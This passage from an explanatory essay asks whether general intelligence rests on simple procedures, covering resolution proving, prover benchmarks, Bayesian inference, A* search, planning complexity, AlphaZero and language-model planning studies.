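| 4 | ¬Grandparent(Ada, w) | Opposite of the conclusion |
| 5 | ¬Parent(Ada, y) ∨ ¬Parent(y, w) | Lines 3 and 4, with x = Ada and z = w |
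| 6 | ¬Parent(Ben, w) | Lines 1 and 5, with y = Ben |
| 7 | Empty clause | Lines 2 and 6, with w = Cleo |

In words, if Ada has no grandchild, then no child of Ada has a child, so Ben has no child. But Cleo is Ben's child, so Ada does have a grandchild. We can also see from the replacement in the last line who the grandchild is.

Earlier systems of logic used steps small enough that a person could see at a glance that each was correct. Robinson dropped this requirement because a computer doesn't need it. He noted that a single resolution step can be too complex for anyone to grasp at once. He proved a small theorem of algebra in three steps, each of which takes a reader some work to check. A system with only one rule is therefore simple partly because each use of the rule does more than a step in the earlier systems.

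Robinson valued his rule for its efficiency and thought it "of no great importance" that the rule was complete by itself. Earlier programs replaced variables with every expression they could build, in larger and larger batches, and checked each batch for a contradiction. For one of Robinson's examples, which has only two clauses, such a program would have to build more than 10^60 expressions before it had the ones it needed. Resolution finds the contradiction in one step, because matching produces the right expressions directly.

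### What completeness guarantees

Robinson proved that resolution is complete. Applying the rule to every pair of clauses, and again to the results, will produce the empty clause after finitely many steps if the conclusion follows from the facts, and never otherwise. The theorem puts no useful limit on how many steps a proof may take. Someone also has to supply the facts, and researchers on the Cyc project set out to do this for common sense.

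When a conclusion doesn't follow, the procedure may run forever. In Robinson's example, the known facts are that zero is a number and that the successor of any number is a number. From these, resolution derives that one is a number, then two, then three, without end. Robinson handled this case by adding a rule that deletes any clause containing a statement that no other clause can cancel.

No collection of such tests can detect every case where a conclusion does not follow, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936. We can describe any computer program in clauses, one for its starting state and others for how each state leads to the next. The conclusion "this program eventually stops" then follows from the clauses exactly when the program does stop. If a procedure could always detect when a conclusion does not follow, we could run it alongside resolution, and one of the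 two would always give an answer. We could then find out whether any given program stops, but no procedure can do this for every program.

Turing showed that no test can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a test existed, someone could write a program that applies the test to its own code, then runs forever if the test predicts that it will stop and stops if the test predicts that it won't. The test would be wrong about that program.

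This limit applies equally to a one-page prover and a million-line prover, so it doesn't favour either view of intelligence. Even the best possible prover can't always answer, so provers can only differ in how many problems they solve and how quickly.

### A very short prover and a champion

The weak claim, that some simple general procedure exists, is true for first-order logic. Bernhard Beckert and Joachim Posegga wrote leanTAP, a theorem prover that assumes the conclusion is false and splits that assumption into cases until every case contains a contradiction. According to KIT's *Lean, Tableau-based Deduction*, leanTAP is sound and complete, and its shortest version is 360 bytes, about the length of three ordinary sentences.

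A later program, leanCoP, works backward from the statement to be proved. It takes a goal, finds a clause containing the goal's negation, and treats the rest of that clause as new goals. *Restricting backtracking in connection calculi* (Otten, 2010) includes the whole core of leanCoP 2.0, which is 22 lines long.

Both programs are written in Prolog, which has matching and search built in, so their length leaves out some of the code we want to count, as it would in the imaginary language with a "plan" command. leanCoP also uses a separate program to turn formulas into clauses and a script to decide which settings to try. Still, the matching and basic search would take a few pages in another language, so the total would stay small.

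Otten compared leanCoP with other provers on 5,051 problems from TPTP, a standard library of test problems, and allowed ten minutes per problem. Some of the problems aren't theorems, so no prover could have scored 100 per cent.

| Prover | Problems proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| leanTAP | 405 | 8% |
| leanCoP 1.0 | 1,105 | 22% |
| Prover9 | 1,664 | 33% |
| leanCoP 2.0 | 1,797 | 36% |
| E | 2,541 | 50% |
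| Vampire | 2,699 | 53% |

leanCoP 2.0, a 22-line core with a script, proved two thirds as many theorems as Vampire, one of the leading systems, and more than Prover9, a much larger program. It also proved 181 theorems that E did not. But it did much worse as the problems got harder. In the easiest quarter of the difficulty scale, leanCoP solved 67 per cent of the problems and E 75 per cent. In the third quarter, leanCoP solved 33 per cent and E 74 per cent.

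More recent results show a larger gap. TPTP also publishes the results of CASC, the annual competition for automatic provers. In the 2025 division for first-order theorems, Vampire solved 455 of 500 problems, E solved 364, and Connect++ solved 102. Connect++ is not a 22-line program, but CASC's *Entrants' System Descriptions* (2026) records that it uses the same inference rules as leanCoP and essentially the same search. We can't compare these figures directly with Otten's, because the problems and computers were different. Vampire also used more than one processor core on 272 of the problems it solved, whereas Connect++ never did. That can't explain the whole gap, because Vampire solved the other 183 with one core.

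### What the larger system adds

Some of Vampire's extra machinery consists of additional principles, most clearly in its treatment of equations. An equation lets a prover replace one side with the other wherever it appears. leanCoP has no rule for this, so Otten had to add axioms stating, for example, that if a equals b then b equals a. Some problems needed several hundred of these axioms, which add many useless steps for the search to try. Vampire uses superposition, which extends resolution with a rule for replacing equals. The rule uses an ordering chosen in advance to avoid replacing a simpler expression with a more complicated one. Given x + 0 = x, it will shorten x + 0 to x but never expand x into x + 0.

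This one idea may explain much of the difference between the provers. On the 100 problems in the 2025 division that involve no equations, Vampire solved about twice as many as Connect++ (91 versus 43), according to TPTP. On the 400 that involve equations, it solved about six times as many (364 versus 59). The two groups of problems may differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if the weaker program lacked a short, general principle.

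*The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) describes several further additions. Before the search begins, Vampire simplifies the problem and discards parts that can't contribute to a proof. It passes simpler subproblems to specialised programs. Suppose it has derived that, for every whole number x, either x has some property P, or 3x is less than 0, or x is at least 1. An arithmetic program finds that the last two alternatives are both false only when x is 0, so Vampire concludes that 0 has property P. Vampire can also reason by induction. It proved that the total of two lists of numbers joined together equals the sum of their separate totals, which requires an argument about lists of every length. As far as Bártek and colleagues knew, two other leading solvers couldn't yet handle such problems.

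Each of these additions has a reason that people can understand, but the choice of what to try next depends far more on trial and error. Vampire has many settings, and Bártek and colleagues advise users to run a schedule of many different strategies, because a single combination of settings will probably not suit the problem.

E's developers explained how they built such schedules in a description submitted to an earlier CASC. They tested about 170 strategies on a large set of TPTP problems and sorted the problems into classes by simple features, such as the number of clauses and the presence of equations. For each class, they chose the strategy that solved the most problems, then the one that solved the most of those remaining, and so on. The rule for building a schedule is short, but the schedule itself records what happened to work on past problems, so it counts as knowledge rather than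 as part of the core procedure.

Even leanCoP improved in both ways. Otten measured the effect of each addition separately. The basic version proved 1,086 theorems, and a different way of turning formulas into clauses raised this only to 1,094. The next version proved 1,256. It dropped any goal that already appeared among the goals it was meant to help prove, and it reused goals it had already proved.

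The largest gain, to 1,560, came from a one-line code change that stops the program from looking for another way to achieve a goal once it has found one. This makes the search incomplete. If Ada had two children and only the younger had a child, the program might choose the elder, fail to find a grandchild, and never try the younger. But in practice, the change saves a lot of work. One problem took 312,831 steps and 84 seconds without it, and 427 steps and less than 0.3 seconds with it.

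Otten then added a schedule, which raised the total to 1,797. The schedule gives 60 per cent of the time to one strategy, 16 per cent to another and smaller shares to the rest, and keeps the last 8 per cent for a complete search so that the guarantee still holds in principle. He chose these shares because they worked well in tests.

The best provers therefore combine a fairly small number of intelligible principles with a lot of tuning. The tuning does not always help, since an older version of Vampire solved 466 of the 500 theorems in 2025, eleven more than the new one. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) reported that Vampire still won every division in July 2026. The university, where much of Vampire is developed, credited fundamental research, a large computing cluster, and a software engineer who turns new research into highly optimised code.

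This is moderately good evidence against the strong claim that the best procedure is also simple. Developers have competed for decades under the same rules, and the winners are large programs. But nobody has proved that a prover needs to be large, and Otten's one-line change shows that a short improvement can go unnoticed for a long time. Robinson drew a similar distinction in 1965 between his one inference principle and several "search principles" for making it efficient, and he expected to need more search principles.

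### When the facts are uncertain

Resolution treats every fact as certain, but most of what people know is only probable. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before we see the evidence E, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The theorem takes one line to prove, because P(H | E) × P(E) and P(E | H) × P(H) both equal the probability that H and E are true.

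Suppose the traveller reaches the station before the last train is due and finds the platform empty. Five per cent of last trains don't run. The platform is empty on 90 per cent of the nights when the train is cancelled and on 10 per cent of the nights when it runs. The probability that the train is cancelled and the platform is empty is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the probability that the train runs and the platform is empty is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The total probability of an empty platform is therefore 0.14, so the probability that the train is cancelled, given the empty platform, is 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32 per cent.

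She then notices that the departure board is blank, which happens on 80 per cent of nights with a cancellation and 5 per cent of nights without one. If the board and the platform are independent once we know whether the train is running, she can apply the theorem again. The two products become 0.045 × 0.8 = 0.036 and 0.095 × 0.05 = 0.00475, and the probability of a cancellation rises to about 88 per cent.

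This general account of inference from evidence is about as simple as anyone could hope for. It doesn't determine the starting probabilities, though universal induction offers one way to choose them. Applying the account can also take a great deal of computation and memory. A complete description of 30 yes-or-no facts, for example, needs a probability for each of more than a billion combinations.

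Bayesian networks, diagrams with an arrow from each fact to the facts that depend on it directly, greatly reduce the amount of information needed. The traveller's network has an arrow from "cancelled" to "platform empty" and another from "cancelled" to "board blank". If each of the 30 facts depends directly on at most three others, at most 240 numbers describe the whole situation. Even then, finding the probability of one fact given another may still require adding up the probabilities of a huge number of combinations.

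In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, including thousands of scheduling, routing and design problems. Nearly all experts believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, though nobody has proved it.

We can see why by encoding a logic problem in a network. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)" true. The formulas usually have many more variables, and the problem is a standard example of an NP-hard one. We can build a network in which a fair coin decides each variable and a final fact, F, is true exactly when the formula is true. With n variables, the probability of F is the number of assignments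 that make the formula true, divided by 2^n. This probability is above zero exactly when a solution exists, so an algorithm that always computed it quickly would also solve satisfiability quickly.

Approximating the answer is NP-hard too, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. Suppose an algorithm could always estimate probabilities to within less than 0.5, which is barely better than saying "one half" every time. We could use it to estimate the probability that A is true, given that F is true. Provided the puzzle has a solution, an estimate of at least 0.5 means the real probability is above zero, so A is true in some solution. An estimate below 0.5 means the real probability is less than one, so A is false in some solution. We then fix A at that value and do the same for B and each remaining variable. The resulting values solve the puzzle if it has a solution, and we can quickly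 check whether they do.

These worst-case theorems imply, on the usual assumption, that every inference algorithm is slow on some networks, but not that it is slow on the networks people care about. If at most one path connects any two facts in the diagram, and each fact depends directly on only a few others, a short algorithm finds exact answers in time roughly proportional to the network's size. Sampling is also easy when there is no evidence. Simulating a network 10,000 times and counting how often a fact comes out true will nearly always give its probability to within two percentage points. Rare evidence makes this slow, because if only one simulation in a billion agrees with what we have seen, we have to throw nearly all of them away. In 1997, Dagum and Luby showed that a sampling method is efficient when there are few observations and none of the probabilities in the network is close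 to zero.

Good performance on ordinary problems is not guaranteed either. A network from medicine or engineering may have so many connections that exact methods fail. Whether typical cases are hard depends on where the problems come from, so we cannot determine it from theorems about worst cases.

The hardness results rule out any procedure, simple or complicated, that is both accurate and fast on every network. A system with limited time therefore has to exploit the structure of the problems it meets. It could do so with many special-purpose methods, as the many-mechanisms view suggests, or with a short learning procedure that discovers what works, and the theorems don't rule out either.

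### Simple checkers and learned provers

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. To check the proof about Ada, a program only has to confirm that each of the last three lines follows from the lines it cites. Mathematicians now write many proofs in a formal language called Lean. Its core checker is a few thousand lines of code and works for every branch of mathematics that Lean can express.

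Any such checker also gives us a simple and complete prover. The prover lists all possible texts, shortest first, and stops when the checker accepts one as a proof of the desired theorem. This is useless for the same reason that exhaustive chess search is. A practical prover adds a way of choosing which steps to try.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, learns which proof steps to try. A large neural network takes the current state of a proof in Lean, suggests next steps and estimates how promising each approach is. A search procedure explores the suggestions, and Lean rejects any invalid step. To train the network, the developers first used a language model to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these statements, and each success made the network more likely to suggest similar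 steps.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved completely. A companion system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

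In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit, writing its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Contest officials graded Google DeepMind's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Another company, Harmonic, reported that its system Aristotle had produced Lean-checked solutions to five problems. By January 2026, a combination of Aristotle and OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro had produced a Lean proof that settled a research question about factorials posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

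A language model can write a long proof that sounds right but contains a subtle mistake, so a proof in prose is only as reliable as the people who have read it. When the formal checker Lean accepts a proof, each step is valid unless Lean itself has a bug, so nobody needs to trust the network that suggested the steps. Even conventional provers don't always produce a proof that can be checked. In the 2025 results that TPTP published, the prover iProver solved 367 first-order theorems but produced proofs for only 278 of them. Developers now compete on proof checking too, and TU Wien Informatics reported that one of its own programs, GAPT, was recognized as the best proof checker in 2026.

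Formally checking a proof doesn't show that the statement it proves means what its author intended. If someone mistakenly wrote the rule about grandparents as "if x is a parent of y, and x is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z", a checker would accept a proof that Ada is the grandparent of her own son. So mathematicians still have to read the statement, even if they don't read the proof.

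AlphaProof, Vampire and E all search through combinations of a small set of valid steps, using past results to decide where to search. E's developers recorded those results in a table of strategies, while AlphaProof stores them in billions of learned numbers. Such systems' success supports the view that a simple procedure for finding proofs can achieve a lot once it has enough experience to guide it. It is weaker evidence that choosing good steps is simple, because nobody can yet explain briefly how AlphaProof's trained network chooses them, or say whether its internal steps resemble resolution.

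## Finding a route from one state to another

A theorem prover looks for a chain of valid steps from the facts to a conclusion. Planning has the same form, with actions in place of proof steps, and its basic procedure is just as short. The planner keeps a list of the states it has reached, starting with the present one, and the best route it has found to each. It picks a state from the list and checks whether it is a goal. If it is, the planner stops and returns the route. Otherwise it expands the state, which means working out every state that one action can lead to. It adds these to the list, unless it already has a route to them that is at least as good, and picks again. If no states are left to pick, there is no plan.

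Many general search methods fit this outline and differ only in which state they pick. Picking the state added earliest gives breadth-first search, which finds a plan with the fewest actions. Picking the one added most recently gives depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. Picking the state whose route so far has the lowest total weight gives the shortest-path algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959.

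### Six towns

A driver in Ashby wants the shortest route to Ford, and has a map of six towns.

| Road | Length (km) |
|---|---|
| Ashby to Colne | 3 |
| Ashby to Brook | 5 |
| Ashby to Dale | 6 |
| Colne to Elm | 4 |
| Brook to Ford | 7 |
| Dale to Ford | 7 |
| Elm to Ford | 15 |

Cheapest-path search expands Ashby, then Colne (3 km away), Brook (5), Dale (6) and Elm (7). By then it has found routes to Ford of 12, 13 and 22 km. It picks Ford at 12 km and stops, having expanded all five other towns, including Colne and Elm, which lie in the wrong direction.

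Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published a better rule in 1968, called A* (pronounced "A star"). It picks the state n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the best known route from the start to n, and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the cost from n to the goal. The driver can use straight-line distances to Ford, which are 10 km from Ashby, 6 from Brook, 12 from Colne, 4 from Dale and 14 from Elm.

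| Town picked | List afterwards, with g + h |
|---|---|
| Ashby | Dale 6 + 4 = 10, Brook 5 + 6 = 11, Colne 3 + 12 = 15 |
| Dale | Brook 11, Ford 13 + 0 = 13, Colne 15 |
| Brook | Ford 12 + 0 = 12, Colne 15 |
| Ford | Stop, with the 12 km route through Brook |

A* expands three towns instead of five. It reaches Ford through Dale before it has found the best route, so it can't stop until it picks the goal for expansion.

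A* always finds the shortest route if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that h(n) never exceeds the true remaining distance. Straight-line distance qualifies because no road is shorter than a straight line. Suppose A* were about to return a longer route. Some town on the shortest route would still be on the list, with its correct g. Its g + h couldn't exceed the length of the shortest route, so A* would pick that town first. If the driver had estimated 9 km from Brook, where the true distance is 7 km, Brook's total would have been 14 km, and A* would have returned the 13 km route through Dale.

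Checking admissibility directly would mean knowing the true cost from every state. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, instead prove two properties that are easier to check. The estimate must be zero at every goal, and no action may lower it by more than the action costs:

h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′)

Here c(a) is the cost of action a, which leads from state s to state s′. Along any plan, the estimate then falls by at most the plan's total cost and ends at zero, so it can't have started above that total.

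If h is zero everywhere, A* is the same as Dijkstra's algorithm. If h is always exactly right, A* can go straight to the goal with almost no searching. The same one-line rule covers both cases and everything in between, and how well it works depends almost entirely on h.

### When actions can go wrong

A route is a complete plan only if every action has the expected result. When outcomes are uncertain, the planner needs to know what to do in each state it might end up in. Richard Bellman's equation from the 1950s describes the best choice:

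V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of state s, the total reward that someone can expect from there by always choosing the best action. The letter a stands for an available action, and R(s, a) is its immediate reward, which is negative if the action carries a penalty. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and Σ means adding up over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. A state's value is therefore the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, for the action that makes this sum largest.

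Suppose the bridge between Brook and Ford is closed one day in four, and the driver can find this out only in Brook. If it is closed, she has to drive another 18 km, back to Ashby and then through Dale. If each kilometre has a reward of −1 and γ is 1, the value of driving to Brook is −5 + 0.75 × (−7) + 0.25 × (−18) = −14.75. The value of driving to Dale is higher, at −6 − 7 = −13, so she should now go through Dale.

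V appears on both sides of the equation, but a computer can guess a value for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and repeat with the results. If γ is below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge on the correct ones. This procedure is also short and general. AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable world, plans with the same kind of recursion. But each round has to visit every state, which is easy for six towns but impossible for chess.

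### The General Problem Solver

In 1957, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver, a program whose name reflected the simple-core view. It kept its problem-solving method separate from its knowledge of particular problems. The method, called means-ends analysis, compared the present state with the goal, chose the most important difference, and looked up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action wasn't possible yet, the program made the missing condition a new goal and applied the same method to it.

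The traveller who missed her last train could plan this way. The difference between her state and her goal is that she isn't at home, and the night bus reduces this difference. To take the bus, she has to be at the market square with a ticket. The ticket machine is in the station hall, so she buys a ticket there. Because she works backward from what is missing, she doesn't have to consider all the other things she could do at the station.

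The program proved theorems in logic and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. By 1969, George Ernst and Newell had applied it to eleven kinds of problem, including symbolic integration, analysing the grammar of sentences, and getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. That was an achievement for one method, but the problems were all small and well defined.

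The program did not become general, partly because someone had to describe each new problem for it by listing the possible states and actions, the kinds of difference between states, which differences mattered most, and which actions reduced them. Much of the intelligence went into that description, which the program couldn't write. Goals can also interfere with each other. If the traveller deals with "be at the market square" before "have a ticket", she has to walk back to the station and undo what she has just achieved. Ranking the differences well prevents this in some problems, but in others the goals interfere in any order. Larger problems also had far more possible combinations than the program could search.

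### Ten trillion positions

The 15-puzzle shows how quickly the number of states grows. Fifteen numbered tiles and one gap fill a four-by-four frame, and a move slides a tile into the gap. Half of the 16! arrangements of tiles and gap are reachable from any given start, which makes 10,461,394,944,000 states, or about 10^13. A computer that examined a million states a second would need four months to get through them all. The five-by-five version has the same rules but about 8 × 10^24 reachable states, which would take the same computer about 250 billion years.

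In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that planning is PSPACE-complete when yes-or-no facts describe each state. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Complete" means that planning is at least as hard as any other problem in the class.

Planning belongs to the class because a program can search for a plan by repeated halving. With n facts there are 2^n states, so a plan that never repeats a state has fewer than 2^n actions. The program tries every state as the midpoint of the plan and checks in the same way whether each half is possible, reusing the same memory for the second half. After n halvings, only single actions remain to check. The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but it never has to store more than roughly n states at once.

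Planning is also as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because a planning problem can represent the workings of any computer with limited memory. Each memory cell becomes a set of facts, each step of the computer becomes an action, and the goal is that the computer has stopped with the answer "yes". A method that could always quickly determine whether a plan exists could therefore quickly answer every question in PSPACE. Nearly all experts think such a method is impossible, as they do for NP-hard problems.

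PSPACE includes all the problems in NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and probably many harder ones. A solution to a satisfiability puzzle needs at most one value for each variable, whereas the shortest plan can be exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2^n − 1 moves with n disks, so twenty disks take more than a million. A long plan can still be easy to find. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes a rule for finding any move in the Tower of Hanoi from the move's number in binary. The position of the last 1 shows which disk to move, and each disk goes round the pegs in a fixed direction.

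Like the hardness results for inference, Bylander's theorem is about the worst case and applies equally to short and long planners.

### Where the difficulty goes

Part of the difficulty is in building the model. The driver's search was easy partly because someone had already drawn the map. In planning competitions, people describe each action in a standard language, PDDL, by listing what must be true beforehand and what the action makes true or false. Mistakes in the model can be hard to notice. When Pereira and colleagues added automatic checks to their planner, they found that a training problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition had a robot standing on a tile that was also listed as clear, so another robot could move onto the same tile.

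A better heuristic can greatly reduce the number of positions a search examines, with little change to the search procedure. In the 15-puzzle, a simple heuristic adds up how many squares each tile is from its place, horizontally and vertically. It never overestimates the number of moves left, because each move brings at most one tile one square closer. In 2002, Richard Korf and Ariel Felner reported that a search with this heuristic examined about 400 million positions for a typical puzzle. They then divided the tiles into a group of seven and a group of eight and, for every placement of each group, stored the fewest moves its own tiles would need. The sum of the two stored numbers also never overestimates, and a search using it examined well under a million positions. The tables had about 577 million entries, which a short program had computed in advance.

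Each of these estimates is the length of a solution to an easier version of the problem. Straight-line distance ignores the roads, and the simple estimate for the 15-puzzle lets tiles pass through each other. A popular heuristic called FF assumes that actions never make anything false. In that version, the traveller would still be in the station hall after walking to the market square, and spending her money wouldn't leave her with less. Such problems are much easier because a planner never has to undo anything.

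The remaining choice is which details to ignore, often called the choice of abstraction, and there is less agreement on a short general rule for making it. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) describes programs that choose which parts of a problem to keep, much as Korf and Felner chose groups of tiles. Large language models (LLMs), networks trained mainly to continue text, wrote a separate program for each type of problem through repeated variation and selection. The resulting heuristics matched or beat the best systematic way of choosing in five of seven problem types, and fell short in the two where small, standard choices already worked well.

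In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) looked for heuristics that work on any planning problem. They started some runs from FF and others from a blind heuristic, which gives no guidance. In each run, they had language models rewrite the code 320 times and kept versions that were accurate, fast or both. On eight types of problem not used in the runs, the best heuristic produced this way solved more problems than the strongest one designed by people. Runs that started from the blind heuristic did better than those that started from FF, though one of the programs they produced was a variant of FF.

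These results suggest that experts had missed some good general heuristics despite decades of work, so the best known planner may not be the best possible one. Gestrin and Seipp also found a trade-off between accuracy and speed. With a more accurate heuristic, a planner examines fewer states but spends longer on each one. The best choice therefore depends on the problem and the time available, which fits poorly with the idea of a single best procedure.

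### A short search with a learned heuristic

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned its heuristic instead of getting one from its designers. It combines a short search procedure with a neural network that takes a position in chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and produces a probability for each move, indicating how promising the move looks, and an estimate of who will win.

To choose a move, AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations. Starting from the present position, it repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

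Q(s, a) + c × p(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average result so far of trying move a in position s, p(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s) and N(s, a) count how often the search has visited the position and tried the move, and c controls how much the search explores. The search therefore tends to choose a move if it has worked well, or if the network gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 such rounds for each move, then plays a move that it has tried often.

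AlphaZero then learns from its own games. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the moves the search chose, and its estimates towards the actual results of the games. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from. The procedure takes a page or two to describe. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, with the rest drawn. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

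AlphaZero needed the rules of each game to work out what a move leads to. MuZero, its 2019 successor, learned to predict this too. One part of its network turns what it observes into a list of numbers, another predicts how an action changes those numbers and what reward follows, and a third estimates how good the situation is and which moves are promising. The search runs entirely on these numbers. MuZero only has to predict what matters for choosing an action, not what the screen or board will look like, so it learns its own abstraction. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari games.

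Removing the search and playing the move the network rates highest shows how much the search contributes. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, the earlier program that learned only Go. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating, the complete program scored 5,185 and the network alone 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program. But the network alone was nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion.

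Larger networks can do more without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) notes that a transformer trained to imitate a strong chess engine can reach grandmaster level without searching during play. But the engine it imitates does search, so the training data already contains the results of search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) points out that the strongest engines still combine search with learned evaluation. The evaluation network in Stockfish 16, for example, learned from an earlier Stockfish that relied on human rules of thumb.

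AlphaZero and MuZero are strong evidence that a simple procedure can learn to plan extremely well within a fixed game. They are weaker evidence that what the procedure learns is simple because, as with AlphaProof, the learned part has no short explanation. DeepMind also used this general procedure to train a separate network for each game, so each network's knowledge was specific to one game.

### Language models and puzzles

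Language models are a different test, because nobody gives them a search procedure or trains a separate network for each type of problem. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) introduced tests based on the kinds of problem used in planning competitions, because earlier tests relied on common sense and couldn't distinguish planning from remembering. The best language models of the time did poorly even at producing simple plans.

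The main test in this line of work is Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. "Mystery Blocksworld" has the same structure but gives the actions and facts misleading names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), it solved only 247 of 600 Mystery problems (41 per cent), while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600, in about a quarter of a second each. If the model had been running a general planning procedure, changing the names should have made little difference.

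In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a much louder dispute with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a checker-swapping puzzle, and a river crossing in which no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. They took 25 answers per model at each size and checked every move with a simulator. In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

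Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He pointed out that the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the test had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. He also argued that models sometimes cut a long list of moves short on purpose. When he asked for a program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). But he ran too few trials for firm statistics, and a model could have remembered this well-known program.

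In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases and answered the other criticisms. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models ran out of space. They also reported failures on the river crossing with only three pairs, which takes eleven moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at each puzzle size. Even when it had to produce only a few moves at a time, it began to fail at around eight disks. But a bigger puzzle can be easier if it leaves more room for mistakes. Gemini solved river crossings with a hundred pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

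Simple arithmetic explains part of the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets H moves right with probability p^H. The chance of a perfect answer falls to one half after 69 moves at p = 0.99, and after 693 moves at p = 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to explain how a tiny gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes. Real models don't fit the formula exactly, since their accuracy changes along the way and they sometimes correct themselves. Shojaee and colleagues also saw one model make its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten, which a constant error rate wouldn't explain.

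*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into very small steps for language models and completes more than a million of them without a mistake. This shows that models can execute steps reliably within a suitable procedure, but people designed the procedure. Newer models working alone still have trouble with longer puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the tests to nine puzzles and to models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. It argues that performance collapses once a model can no longer keep track of the puzzle's state.

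The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning, because the next move always follows from a fixed rule. Failing at it shows that a model can't reliably carry out a simple procedure for hundreds of steps, which is a different weakness from being unable to find a plan.

### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used harder planning problems and compared language models with specialised programs called classical planners. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight problem types, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. In a second round, the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings.

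| System | Solved with ordinary names, out of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

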